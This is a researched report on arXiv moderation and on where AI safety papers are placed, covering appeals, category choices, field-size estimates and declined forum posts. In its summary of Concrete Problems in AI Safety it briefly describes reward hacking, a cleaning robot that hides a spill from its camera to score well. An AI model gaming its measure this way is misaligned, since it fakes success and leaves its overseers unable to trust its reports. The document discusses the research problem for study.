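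In some cases arXiv will not consider an appeal until a conventional journal has accepted the paper. This can take months, which removes the main advantage of a preprint. In 2016 Nautilus reported that a paper arXiv had declined could still be posted there once a peer-reviewed journal accepted it, but arXiv no longer guarantees this.

Appeals against a category have a different weakness, because arXiv does not announce a public paper again when it changes the category. If the interpretability researcher's paper had been announced only in cs.LG, a successful appeal would put cs.AI on its first page, but subscribers to the cs.AI mailing would never receive it as a new paper.

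### The complaint that decisions are opaque and uneven

Authors complained about secrecy throughout the 2010s. *Non-standard Models and the Sociology of Cosmology* (2013), a critique of how cosmologists treat unorthodox ideas, quotes arXiv as saying, "We are not obligated to provide substantive reasons for every rejection". arXiv added that moderators rarely wrote more than a sentence or two, often in a form unsuitable for authors.

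Physics Today (2016) reported that the physicist Nicolas Gisin had publicly accused arXiv's moderators of blacklisting two of his students. arXiv took several months to decline the students' paper arguing that nothing can fall into a black hole, then quickly declined a second paper by them. Ginsparg denied that there was a blacklist and thought the papers contained elementary errors. A peer-reviewed journal later published the first paper, so its referees and arXiv's moderator reached opposite conclusions about the same work. The case is weak evidence about appeals because the students never appealed.

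Baez and Helbig (2022) describe a dispute that went through an appeal. Phillip Helbig, an astrophysicist, wrote a review paper that a leading astronomy journal accepted, and arXiv moved it from astrophysics to general physics. Helbig writes that he waited more than three months for a reason and more than four for the appeal to end, and that the chair of the physics committee said he could not investigate disputes over individual papers. Helbig called on arXiv to notify authors of every reclassification, give concrete reasons and let an outside body hear final appeals. The account gives only one side of the dispute, since arXiv does not discuss individual papers with third parties.

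Moderators say in their defence that they are not referees and have very little time. *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of the job, gives a typical day as about 10 papers in 10 minutes. At that rate, the 15,000 submissions of an average month in 2020 took 250 hours. Even a quick peer review of half an hour per paper would have taken 7,500 hours, or almost 39 hours a month from every volunteer, which was not feasible.

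Lack of time explains why authors get no detailed feedback, but it is a weaker excuse for not telling them the grounds for declining their paper. Moderators already write a sentence or two when they decline a paper, and picking "research proposal" or "out of scope" from a list would take seconds. The stronger argument for withholding the reason is that authors could dispute it, and staff or volunteers would then have to answer.

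The line between moderation and refereeing is also less clear than the defence implies. A moderator who rejects an x-ray study because its test set is too small has judged the evidence, as a referee would. One physics moderator told Reyes-Galindo that he had occasionally spent two or three hours on a doubtful paper.

The physicist Silagadze (2023) accepted that arXiv needed some moderation but proposed giving much of the work to its users. Anyone could submit, and users would earn a reputation from how others rated their papers. Removing a paper would take a certain number of votes. This would make decisions less dependent on a single moderator, but it would give popular authors more power over unpopular ideas. arXiv's users had also shown little interest in such a system. Respondents to a 2016 survey, close to 40,000 people, strongly opposed turning arXiv into a social network but supported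 checks on quality and classification. The survey probably underrepresented people whom arXiv had shut out.

arXiv's own leaders admit that moderation is uneven to some extent. Ginsparg wrote of "minor policy differences" between moderators of different subjects. Sigurdsson went further, observing that papers often end up on hold or rejected at the boundaries between academic fields with different standards. It is hard to tell how large the differences are. arXiv rejected slightly under 1% of physics submissions outright in the year to June 2015, but that figure does not cover computer science or count papers that moderators delayed or moved. AI safety papers often combine computer science with philosophy, law or security, so more of them than usual fall at the boundaries Sigurdsson described.

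## 2016 to now: which categories AI safety papers are placed in

Until the mid-2010s, AI safety research was mostly philosophical and strategic. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field posted on the forum LessWrong, classifies 67% of the field's events from 2005 to 2013 as foundations and strategy. For 2024 to 2026, that share is 6%, and technical work makes up about 60%. The shift affects placement because philosophical essays and neural network experiments belong in different arXiv categories.

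An early and prominent example of the newer kind of paper came from researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system. They described five practical research problems, which a cleaning robot can illustrate:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase on its way to a spill.
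- **Reward hacking:** it covers the spill so that its camera no longer detects any dirt, and so scores well without doing the job.
- **Scalable supervision:** its owner can't inspect every room, so it has to learn from occasional checks.
- **Safe exploration:** it should not try a wet mop on an electrical socket to find out what happens.
- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

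Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He considered most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground safety concerns in real machine learning research.

The paper's primary category is cs.AI, and it is cross-listed to cs.LG. The reverse would have fit arXiv's category descriptions at least as well, since the paper is about machine learning systems and cs.AI excludes machine learning.

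*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found that the number of safety papers published each year has grown at an increasing rate since 2016. It attributes part of the growth to the spread of deep learning, so *Concrete Problems* is better evidence of the change than an explanation for it. Prominent terms in the abstracts included "robust", "control", "agent" and "explore", which come from research on safe reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error without letting it do damage). arXiv's category descriptions place this subject in cs.LG.

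### What the category descriptions cover

Eight categories matter most for AI safety papers. The middle column below is based on *Category Taxonomy*. The last column is an interpretation, because none of the eight descriptions mentions safety.

| Category | Relevant parts of the official scope | Safety work that fits |
|---|---|---|
| cs.LG | Supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning; robustness, explanation, fairness | Training methods; interpretability |
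| cs.AI | Planning, knowledge representation, theorem proving, expert systems, uncertainty | Agent foundations |
| cs.CL | Natural language processing, but not programming languages or logics unrelated to it | Language model behaviour, such as deception or flattery |
| cs.CR | All of security, including authentication and public-key cryptography | Jailbreaks; data leaks; theft of models |
| cs.CY | Social impact, ethics, public policy, law, education | Governance |
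| cs.MA (Multiagent Systems) | Intelligent agents, distributed AI, coordinated interactions | Conflict or collusion between AI agents |
| cs.HC (Human-Computer Interaction) | Human factors, user interfaces, collaborative computing | How people supervise AI systems or trust them too much |
| stat.ML (Machine Learning, within statistics) | Machine learning with a statistical or theoretical grounding | Proofs about what a training method can guarantee |

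The description of cs.AI begins by excluding five subjects that belong to other categories, and these include most of what people now call AI. The topics it lists as its own, such as expert systems, were central to the field before deep learning. Read literally, the description would keep most experiments on language models out of cs.AI, but many authors do not read it that way.

Even arXiv's category descriptions leave the boundaries unclear. The description of cs.AI excludes multiagent systems but includes I.2.11, a class from the ACM's old computing classification that the description of cs.MA also covers. cs.NE (Neural and Evolutionary Computing) lists neural networks among its subjects, which, read literally, would include nearly every modern AI system. cs.LG and stat.ML list almost the same topics and differ mainly in the kind of argument used in their papers.

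Some safety papers fit easily into arXiv's categories. A paper on a new way to train models to refuse dangerous requests belongs in cs.LG, one on AI treaties in cs.CY, and one on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) in cs.CR.

Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an agent that pursues goals would reason and act, is harder to place because it draws on several disciplines. Besides cs.AI, authors could consider cs.GT, which covers game theory and the modelling of agents in games, or econ.TH, an economics category whose description includes decision theory.

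Evaluations have no obvious category either, because they cover different subjects. Testing whether a chatbot lies is about language, and testing whether it can break into a server is about security. A paper arguing that both tests measure the wrong thing might go to cs.CY. Forecasts of AI progress have a more unusual option, cs.GL (General Literature), whose description includes "predictions of future trends".

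### Where 22 papers went

The next table gives the categories of 22 papers, with *Concrete Problems* as the starting point. The other 21 come from the first 50 entries of each of three arXiv listings: *Authors and titles for July 2026* (2026) for cs.AI, *Authors and titles for March 2026* (2026) for all of computer science, and *Authors and titles for December 2024* (2024) for cs.CY. The selection is based on titles and includes some borderline cases, such as papers on machine morality.

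| Paper | Date | Kind of work | Primary | Cross-lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Jun 2016 | Research agenda | cs.AI | cs.LG |
| *HARC* | Jul 2026 | Refusal of harmful requests | cs.AI | cs.CR |
| *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* | Jul 2026 | Training and oversight | cs.AI | None |
| *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* | Jul 2026 | Theory of oversight | cs.AI | cs.GT |
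| *Managed Autonomy at Runtime* | Jul 2026 | Limits on agents | cs.AI | None |
| *Janus* | Jul 2026 | Permissions for agents | cs.AI | cs.CR |
| *Constructive Alignment* | Jul 2026 | Conceptual | cs.AI | cs.CY |
| *Bounded Morality* | Jul 2026 | Conceptual | cs.AI | cs.CY |
| *Two AI Metrics Diverged* | Jul 2026 | Technical governance | cs.AI | None |
| *Embracing Anisotropy* | Mar 2026 | Interpretability | cs.CL | None |
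| *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment* | Mar 2026 | Model behaviour | cs.CL | cs.AI |
| *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* | Mar 2026 | Security and training | cs.CR | cs.LG |
| *MOSAIC* | Mar 2026 | Moral dimensions of models | cs.CY | cs.AI |
| *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* | Mar 2026 | Evaluation | cs.CY | cs.AI, cs.LG |
| *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* | Mar 2026 | Conceptual | cs.CY | cs.AI |
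| *Self-Service or Not?* | Mar 2026 | Governance (EU AI Act) | cs.CY | cs.AI, cs.HC |
| *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (interim) | Dec 2024 | Review of risks | cs.CY | cs.AI |
| *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* | Dec 2024 | Governance | cs.CY | cs.AI |
| *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* | Dec 2024 | Governance | cs.CY | cs.AI |
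| *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* | Dec 2024 | Governance | cs.CY | None |
| *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks, and Impacts* | Dec 2024 | Evaluation | cs.CY | None |
| *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* | Dec 2024 | Model behaviour | cs.CY | cs.CL |

The table can't show what share of safety papers each category holds, because the sample isn't random. One of the three listings covers only cs.AI and another only cs.CY, which guarantees many papers in those categories. The first entries of a month may also differ from later ones, and the best-known recent papers from the large AI companies are missing. The listings give only a paper's current categories, so they don't show whether the authors or a moderator chose them.

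Similar papers in the table are placed in different categories. *Bounded Morality* and *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* are both conceptual papers on morality in machines, but the first has cs.AI as its primary category with a cross-list to cs.CY, and the second has the reverse. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* was written for a workshop on technical AI governance but is only in cs.AI, while the other governance papers have cs.CY as their primary category. *Examining Identity Drift* is only cross-listed to cs.CL, although its subject, how language models behave in conversation, seems to fit that category.

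No paper in the table has cs.LG as its primary category, although the description of cs.LG fits much safety research. Their absence is probably an accident of the sample. Such a paper could only have come from the March listing, and none of the 17 cs.LG papers among its first 50 entries has a title about preventing harm from advanced AI.

### Advice from 2022

In a 2022 online discussion about posting AI safety papers on arXiv, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, recommended cs.CY as the main category for conceptual and philosophical papers. He advised against putting technical deep learning papers only in cs.AI and said they should probably go in cs.LG, cs.CL or cs.CV (computer vision), depending on the subject. He considered stat.ML suitable for a more statistical or theoretical audience.

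Hendrycks wanted safety ideas to reach the wider machine learning community, and posting papers in cs.AI was a poor way to do that at the time. Even in the first nine months of 2023, about five times as many papers had cs.LG as their primary category as had cs.AI.

cs.AI has since grown so much that this reason is weaker. Its July 2026 listing has 4,580 entries, or at least 200 on average for each of the month's mailings. *Authors and titles for recent submissions* (2025), a listing for cs.LG from March 2025, has 943 entries. arXiv's *Computer Science* page defines "recent" as the last five mailings, so that was about 190 per mailing. A safety paper in cs.AI today appears among at least as many others as a cs.LG paper did then, and many of them are about language models. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight*, which is about training and only in cs.AI, is no longer in an obscure place.

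These figures count papers, though, not readers. cs.LG is still the closer match for most work on training and interpretability, and a moderator may move such a paper there anyway. The second half of Hendrycks's advice therefore still applies to authors who want to reach machine learning researchers, but they lose less by ignoring it than they once did.

His advice on conceptual papers involves a trade-off. The cs.CY listing for December 2024 has 337 entries, or about 15 per mailing, so a paper there has less competition. But most papers there are about education, online behaviour or public services, and few people who build AI systems may read the mailing. Another researcher in the 2022 discussion had put a conceptual paper on agent foundations in cs.CY and said it got less attention than more technical work. This is one case, and the paper's subject may explain it better than its category.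 A cross-list to cs.AI, which seven of the table's ten cs.CY papers have, puts a paper in both mailings.

### What placement changes

A paper's primary category largely determines who moderates it. The same jailbreak paper can look routine to one group of moderators and original to another, because security researchers in cs.CR will probably judge it by whether the attack is new and realistic, while cs.CL moderators may care more about what it reveals about language models.

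Placement also affects which readers see a paper on the day it comes out. Counting cross-lists, someone who subscribes only to cs.LG would have received three of the 22 papers in the table. Someone who subscribes only to cs.CR would also have received three, and only *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* would have reached both.

A paper keeps its category after the mailing, and the category affects which datasets include it. *GIANTS* (2026), a project that uses scientific papers to train and test AI systems, groups arXiv's categories into broader domains. Its "ML/AI" domain contains cs.LG, cs.AI, cs.NE and cs.MA. It puts cs.CL under "Language", cs.CY under "Society" and cs.CR under "Theory", alongside computational complexity. The grouping is reasonable, but a researcher who used primary categories to select only "ML/AI" papers would miss 13 of the 22 papers. One of those 13 is the *International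 Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a review of AI risks by dozens of experts.

Cross-lists reduce these losses, and arXiv allows several per paper. One paper in the July listing, on checking informal reasoning, has four. But each extra cross-list gives another group of moderators a reason to look at the paper and possibly object, and disagreements over categories are one cause of long holds. Extra cross-lists also lengthen mailings that are already long. If authors cross-listed every safety paper to five categories, subscribers would soon learn to skip these papers. One or two cross-lists to categories whose readers would use the result are usually enough.

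### Why a search of one category miscounts the field

No published study appears to count AI safety papers by arXiv category. Measuring the field by a single category will miss relevant papers and include irrelevant ones.

A search for cs.AI as the primary category finds nine of the 22 papers. Including cross-lists raises the total to 17. The five still missing are an interpretability paper, a paper on how fine-tuning weakens safety, a position paper on governance, a paper on measuring risks and a study of model behaviour. Many of the 22 papers came from a cs.AI listing, so both searches would probably find a smaller share of a less biased sample.

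The second problem, which is at least as serious, is that cs.AI covers much more than safety. Only eight of the first 50 papers in the July cs.AI listing qualified for the table, even with a generous definition of safety. The others cover subjects such as air traffic control, rare diseases and video games. The growth of cs.AI is therefore poor evidence that safety research is growing. Changes in how authors choose categories can also distort the trend. If researchers began to file language model papers in cs.AI instead of cs.CL, the number of safety papers in cs.AI would increase even if the total number of safety papers stayed the same.

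Keywords help identify safety papers, but they also match unrelated ones. A paper in the March listing has "Alignment" in its title but is about compressing language models, and one in the July listing has "Safe" in its title but is about collecting data from websites. The use of a term can also spread beyond safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety method. *A genealogy of AI safety* found 25 arXiv papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it had become standard practice in machine learning. Most of those later papers may have little to do with safety, but a search for the term counts them all.

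Researchers who study AI safety literature have mostly collected papers without using arXiv's categories. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. For ethics, they used the complete proceedings of two conferences, which contained 1,770 papers. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to safety, so they started with 383 papers from an earlier dataset and added 1,397 from 35 laboratories and other organisations and from individual researchers. This method included recent preprints that conference proceedings would have missed, but it favoured well-known groups over independent authors, and they acknowledge that their selection may be biased. Their own paper is in cs.CY.

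*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a method that depends less on reputation. It worked in three steps:

1. The researchers made lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields, and kept conference papers that matched at least one.
2. A language model read the remaining papers and decided which were relevant. This left 6,442.
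3. The researchers gave each paper a score, which was its number of safety keyword matches divided by its total number of matches.

A paper with three safety matches and one ethics match, for example, scores 3/4 and counts as mixed. Only papers that score exactly 1 count as pure safety. A long paper on deceptive AI therefore counts as mixed if it uses a single ethics keyword, so the number of pure safety papers depends heavily on vocabulary. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.

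*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how safety and ethics research deals with harm to Black people, screened 69,290 papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025. About three quarters came from machine learning conferences and only 2.5% from conferences on ethics and society, so the study is more likely to have missed governance research than work on training.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, counts far more safety papers. Its *AI safety* page counts 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation, and gives the American share as 21%. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, more than 30 times the number in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection. The two counts cover different periods and sources, but those differences can't explain so large a gap on their own.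 ETO evidently counts a much broader range of work as AI safety, so estimates of the field's size are hard to interpret without knowing the definition used.

### How arXiv creates categories

arXiv has added, divided and merged categories for several reasons. The quantitative biology section began with papers from existing areas, as the section on arXiv's early years described. Astrophysics was once a single category, which arXiv later split into six. Discover's *astro-ph Rationalized* quotes the notice, which says that arXiv made the change "by popular request" so that people interested in one branch would have shorter announcements to read. Authors had to choose among the new categories from then on, and arXiv planned to have software sort the older papers once it had enough examples to learn from.

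arXiv can also give one subject two labels. Systems and control, for example, is both cs.SY in computer science and eess.SY in electrical engineering. A paper submitted under either label belongs to the same category, so the two communities do not have to agree on which discipline owns the subject.

arXiv has published only part of its procedure for adding new subjects. According to *Operational Guidelines* (2026), which took effect on 1 July, the Science Advisory Council advises on expansion into new fields and sections. The Editorial Advisory Council organises moderation and creates an editorial committee for each section. Both councils are consultative, and the board of directors has final authority. The guidelines do not specify how many papers a proposed category needs or how researchers should apply for one.

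One public request for a new arXiv category came from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex systems efficiently. Simchi-Levi (2024), an engineering professor at MIT, asked colleagues in October 2024 to sign an appeal for a dedicated category. He and Tianyi Peng of Columbia Business School argued that their field's papers were less visible because they were scattered across computer science, statistics and economics. They wrote that they had to demonstrate strong community support to move forward. *Category Taxonomy* has no separate category for operations research and mentions it only under math.OC (Optimization and Control).

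There is no known public proposal of this kind for AI safety, and no known published response from arXiv, though someone may have asked arXiv privately.

### The case for and against an AI safety category

Simchi-Levi's argument about visibility applies equally well to AI safety. A dedicated category would give readers one mailing to follow instead of five or more. Its moderators would know the field's terms and earlier work. Papers that combine philosophy with machine learning would be less likely to be passed between categories and never accepted. Researchers could also measure the field more consistently, though they would still have to look for safety papers filed elsewhere.

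There are probably enough AI safety papers for a dedicated arXiv category. A typical category received roughly 100 papers a month in 2020. A count that used a language model to classify papers from three leading machine learning conferences found 744 on AI safety in 2025, or 62 a month, and ETO's much broader definition gives about 780 a month. The number of suitable preprints is uncertain, but many existing categories receive fewer than 780 a month.

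A better objection is that the field is hard to define. Moderators would have to decide whether a paper on factual errors, privacy or self-driving cars is about AI safety, and the studies above show how much informed people can disagree. Any boundary would also go out of date. If arXiv had opened the category in 2021, RLHF papers would have belonged in it. By 2025, moderators would have had to either accept over a thousand routine training papers a year or start rejecting the kind of work they had previously accepted.

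Machine learning researchers who read the cs.LG mailing now come across safety papers without looking for them. If those papers moved to their own category, people already interested in them would find them more easily, but others might never see them. Cross-lists to cs.LG would prevent much of this loss of readers, provided authors used them and moderators left them in place.

A third objection concerns the status a category confers. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper on how to define the field, argues that the boundaries of a discipline affect which researchers people regard as experts and include in public debate. It argues that these effects are likely to be stronger when institutions such as journals, funders and university departments adopt the boundaries. An arXiv category would be such a boundary, and a few volunteers would decide who was inside it.

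The line between safety and ethics would be especially contentious. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, and they warn that issues can be neglected when each community keeps to its own agenda. Today cs.LG covers both robustness and fairness, and cs.CY covers both ethics and policy. A safety category could separate these subjects, though the two fields are already largely separate despite arXiv's current categories. Fewer than 10% of the papers examined in *Mind the Gap!* used keywords from both.

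A category that authors could use only as a cross-list would avoid several of these problems. A jailbreak paper would still have cs.CR as its primary category and be reviewed by security moderators, but it would also appear in a safety mailing. Machine learning readers would lose nothing. Someone would still have to keep out irrelevant papers, but a paper excluded by mistake would miss only the safety mailing and would remain on arXiv. The official list describes no cross-list-only category, so arXiv would have to create a new kind of label as well as a new subject.

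Outside collections of the kind Halpern hoped for already do part of this job. The *‘AI safety’ tag* page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website is a hand-compiled list of several hundred items. It includes many arXiv papers but also news stories, social media posts and short fiction, and the selection reflects one person's interests. Another website uses a language model to pick safety papers from arXiv every day and sort them into ten areas, including interpretability, evaluations and governance. Such services can change their definitions quickly because they don't have to consult an advisory council.

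## 2022 to 2024: alignment forum posts submitted to arXiv

Much of the research on aligning AI systems with their makers' goals never reached arXiv's moderators because researchers published it only as posts on LessWrong and its sister site for technical work, the Alignment Forum, which opened in October 2018. According to the encyclopedia entry *AI Alignment Forum*, the site's founders wanted a place where leading researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could learn the field. One researcher who had come to the forum from neuroscience thought it far better than a journal, because experts discussed posts in public comments but discussed journal articles in private.

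### The argument for using arXiv

People outside the forums had trouble finding and citing this work. In August 2022 the researcher Jan Brauner urged forum authors to put more of it on arXiv. He pointed out that arXiv papers appear in Google Scholar and in newsletters and reading tools built around arXiv. Google Scholar also counts citations, which readers take as a sign that a paper is worth their time, so early citations tend to bring more. Brauner hoped some new readers would build on alignment research or send useful criticism.

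He was also unsure whether other academics would credit a forum post as the original contribution if someone extended an idea that existed only there. Machine learning researchers would find an arXiv paper easier to cite.

Several replies supported him. A former research consultant, who had summarised evidence for companies and governments, had almost always left out anything that Google Scholar and publication repositories didn't index. Another person valued arXiv as a neutral venue because some readers found the LessWrong community odd and might judge a paper by where it appeared.

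arXiv wasn't the only possible solution to the indexing problem. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a post from January 2023, asked for a button that would generate a reference, as the mathematics site MathOverflow already had. One reply called this easy to build but of limited use unless Google Scholar also covered the forums. Gwern Branwen answered that he had got his own website into Google Scholar by adding a few lines of hidden data to each page, such as the title, author and date. Better indexing would not make a forum respectable, though. In *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source*, a student writing a dissertation in late 2024 asked how to justify citing LessWrong at all.

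Some people doubted that arXiv was worth the trouble. One argued that anyone searching for an AI safety topic would find the forum posts first, and that web pages were easier to read than PDFs. Another said that some authors avoided publicity for fear of speeding up AI development. Brauner himself thought that most posts did not belong on arXiv, but that it suited substantial research of interest well beyond LessWrong, such as Ajeya Cotra's draft report on when transformative AI might arrive.

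The dispute resumed in March 2023, when the machine learning researcher David Krueger argued that alignment researchers should write for existing academic communities. He suggested that people who didn't publish formally were protecting themselves from competition, since anyone who wanted to work on their topic had to talk to them. Others found this implausible because anyone could read the posts for free. They thought the authors had judged that formal papers took too much time away from research. One reply was that authors do all the work of writing a paper while most of the benefit goes to other people, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little.

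### Neel Nanda's two refusals

Brauner had written that submission could "sometimes" be as easy as making a PDF of a post, and Neel Nanda tried it. In *Interlude*, Nanda explained that he had left the AI company Anthropic a few months earlier and was doing independent research. He had been studying "grokking", in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly starts to get new examples right.

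Nanda's network learned addition modulo 113, in which totals start again from zero at 113, as hours do on a clock. It trained on about 3,830 of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums, or 30%. Nanda then studied the trained network's internal workings to find out how it solved the others, an approach called mechanistic interpretability.

Nanda printed the forum post to a PDF and uploaded it. arXiv declined it as a "Blog post", a type of content it does not accept. He then paid someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX and resubmitted it, but arXiv declined it again without an explanation. He thought that was fair enough given how many submissions arXiv must receive, but he gave up for the time being and took the experience as evidence that posting there was not easy.

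Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) developed the research into *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They presented it as a demonstration that researchers can fully reverse engineer a trained network. arXiv posted the paper in January 2023. Nanda later called it one of the coolest pieces of research he had done, though he thought people often overrated it. He also thought he had chosen his problem well, partly because such a small network was unusually easy to analyse.

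This resembles the case of Gisin's students, who published their black hole paper in a journal after arXiv declined it. But the ICLR referees read a new paper with five authors, not the text that arXiv's moderators had declined. Their approval shows that the research was sound, but it is weaker evidence that the moderators misjudged the earlier versions.

### Steven Byrnes's book and David Manheim's papers

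arXiv also declined a much longer work. Steven Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) is a series of 15 posts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, built on principles similar to the brain's. One of its central questions is what programmers could put in such a system's reward function, the part that defines what it finds rewarding, so that it would not be indifferent to human welfare. Byrnes hired someone to typeset the series with Typst, an alternative to LaTeX. The result was a 225-page PDF.

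arXiv gave him no reason. He was reluctant to guess but listed some possibilities: the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, and content that was interdisciplinary "in a weird way" and light on mathematics.

David Manheim, by contrast, had posted four papers that grew out of forum discussions or similar work, and arXiv had never objected to any of them as unscientific. The best known, written with Scott Garrabrant, classifies the ways in which Goodhart's law can operate, the law being that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. By Manheim's count, other papers cited it seven times in its first year and about 50 times after that. Two others were more recent and had no citations on Google Scholar yet. He regretted the fourth, on "dynamic safety envelopes", which he considered poorly researched and already out of date when he posted it.

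### What a conversion costs

Brauner estimated that a submission takes less than an hour if all goes well. David Holmes, who had 28 papers on arXiv, though none in computer science, needed under 15 minutes. Both figures are for uploading a document that already looks like a paper. Manheim's estimates include turning the original work into one:

| Paper | Work before conversion | Extra work for the arXiv version |
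|---|---|---|
| Goodhart's law | Well under 300 hours on the post, and about 50 on comments and discussion | About 100 hours, shared among several people |
| Report on a project modelling AI risk | Most of a project that took 1,000 to 3,000 hours | A few dozen hours of editing, costing about $2,000 |
| Why people work on agent foundations | Under 20 hours of writing; most of the reading was for the project above | 109 to 149 hours |

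The last figure is the most reliable because part of it comes from a log. Issa Rice, who wrote the original post, recorded 89 hours on the conversion, and Manheim thought he had added another 20 to 60. Much of that time went on extra writing, figures and citations, which improved the paper. Manheim thought that adopting a more scholarly style and struggling with LaTeX's margins and diagrams did not improve it.

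Hendrycks suggested as a rule of thumb that work that took less than 300 hours probably should not go on arXiv. He said moderators had warned some professors that they would likely reject papers no better than a Stanford undergraduate team project. He added that a researcher's first project is usually below the standard. He also recommended using the layout of a major machine learning conference.

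The 300-hour figure is his own, not arXiv's, and it predicts these outcomes poorly. Rice and Manheim spent at most about 170 hours writing and converting the paper on agent foundations, not counting the reading behind it, and arXiv accepted it. Byrnes would have had to research and write a page every 80 minutes to finish his book in under 300 hours, and arXiv declined it. The rule is more sensible as advice, because it discourages people from sending moderators half-finished ideas. Hendrycks worried that too many of those would make arXiv less welcoming to the whole field.

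### Why arXiv may have declined them

Most people in the discussion blamed the format. Nanda's first notice supports this explanation, and one commenter reported that Dietterich, the moderator who chairs arXiv's computer science committee, had a good impression of the analysis. Someone else had formatted a Word document to look like a LaTeX paper and got it through without difficulty. But Nanda's LaTeX version failed moderation, while the report on modelling AI risk passed even though it had not been converted to LaTeX and used screenshots for diagrams. A conventional layout probably helps a paper avoid attention, but it was neither required nor enough to get a paper accepted.

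"Blog post" can also describe a kind of writing. A post may be written informally, for readers who know earlier posts, and without a survey of related research. Converting it to LaTeX changes none of this. An objection to this kind of writing would explain Nanda's second refusal and fits Byrnes's own list of possible faults, while Manheim's Goodhart and agent foundations papers were both substantially rewritten. This is the most plausible of these explanations, but it is uncertain because one commenter thought Nanda's post already read much like a standard paper, with an introduction and a list of contributions.

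Another participant wrote that arXiv had previously refused AI safety work, that its moderators "especially hate" independent researchers without a doctorate or a good affiliation, and that decisions took weeks and came without explanation or any chance of appeal. The commenter was wrong about appeals, since arXiv has a process for them, but authors do often get little explanation. The commenter did not name any paper that arXiv had refused.

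The evidence on affiliation is mixed. Nanda was independent when arXiv declined his post, and the paper it later accepted had co-authors with university positions. But that paper also had new text and a new structure, so it is impossible to tell which change mattered. Manheim had submitted papers without an affiliation and, as far as he remembered, without mentioning a doctorate. On the Goodhart paper, Garrabrant did list an affiliation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is a nonprofit rather than a university. Lack of an affiliation was clearly not an absolute bar, but it could still have counted against a borderline paper, because some of arXiv's physics moderators told Reyes-Galindo that they looked for familiar names.

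Hostility to AI safety is the weakest explanation for the known refusals. Nanda's paper was about a small network doing addition, and a moderator could have read the abstract without thinking of dangerous AI. arXiv had also accepted far more provocative work by then, including Joe Carlsmith's report on the existential risk from AI systems that seek power and a paper by Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika on analysing such risks. These papers rule out a ban on the subject in 2022, but arXiv may still have been reluctant earlier, or have held safety papers that resemble philosophy to a somewhat higher standard.

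The story also became exaggerated as people repeated it. In the 2023 debate, one participant recalled arXiv's moderators saying "pretty explicitly" that they did not want forum posts. Brauner replied that he did not know where this came from. Another participant pointed to papers that arXiv had posted in cs.LG even though they clearly came from the alignment community and were not especially well formatted.

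### How much a few cases can show

Converting a good post to a PDF or LaTeX does not guarantee acceptance, since arXiv has refused submissions from Nanda. Alignment work by an unaffiliated author can still get in, as Manheim's papers did.

Authors' online accounts are not a reliable measure of how often arXiv declines forum posts, because people are more likely to mention a surprising refusal than an acceptance. Suppose that forum authors submitted 210 posts and arXiv declined 10. If half of the declined authors mentioned it online, and only one in 20 of the others did, a reader would see 5 refusals and 10 acceptances. The refusal rate would appear to be 33% when it was actually under 5%. Online accounts can also understate the difficulty of getting a post onto arXiv, since authors who expected a refusal or could not find an endorser never submitted.

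To measure a bias against safety papers, researchers would have to compare them with similar machine learning papers by authors of similar standing. They would need arXiv to release data on declined submissions, or they would have to ask a large sample of authors about all their submissions, including those that went through without problems.

### Where else the work can go

Byrnes put his PDF on the Open Science Framework (OSF), which hosts preprints from many disciplines, and said it seemed fine. The commenter who accused arXiv of bias recommended PhilPapers, a philosophy index and archive, saying its moderation was milder. An author can also leave the work on the forum.

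A paper on OSF has a stable address and is easier to cite than a post, but it does not go out in arXiv's daily mailings, so machine learning researchers who find new papers that way will miss it. It is also absent from collections based on arXiv's categories. This may matter little for a long introduction like Byrnes's, which readers mostly find through links and recommendations, but it would matter more for a technical result that needs attention from cs.LG readers.

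A paper posted on OSF was not necessarily rejected by arXiv. *The Moral Compass as a Design Constraint*, a 2026 preprint that applies ergonomics to AGI safety, is on an OSF server, but there is no evidence that its authors submitted it to arXiv first.

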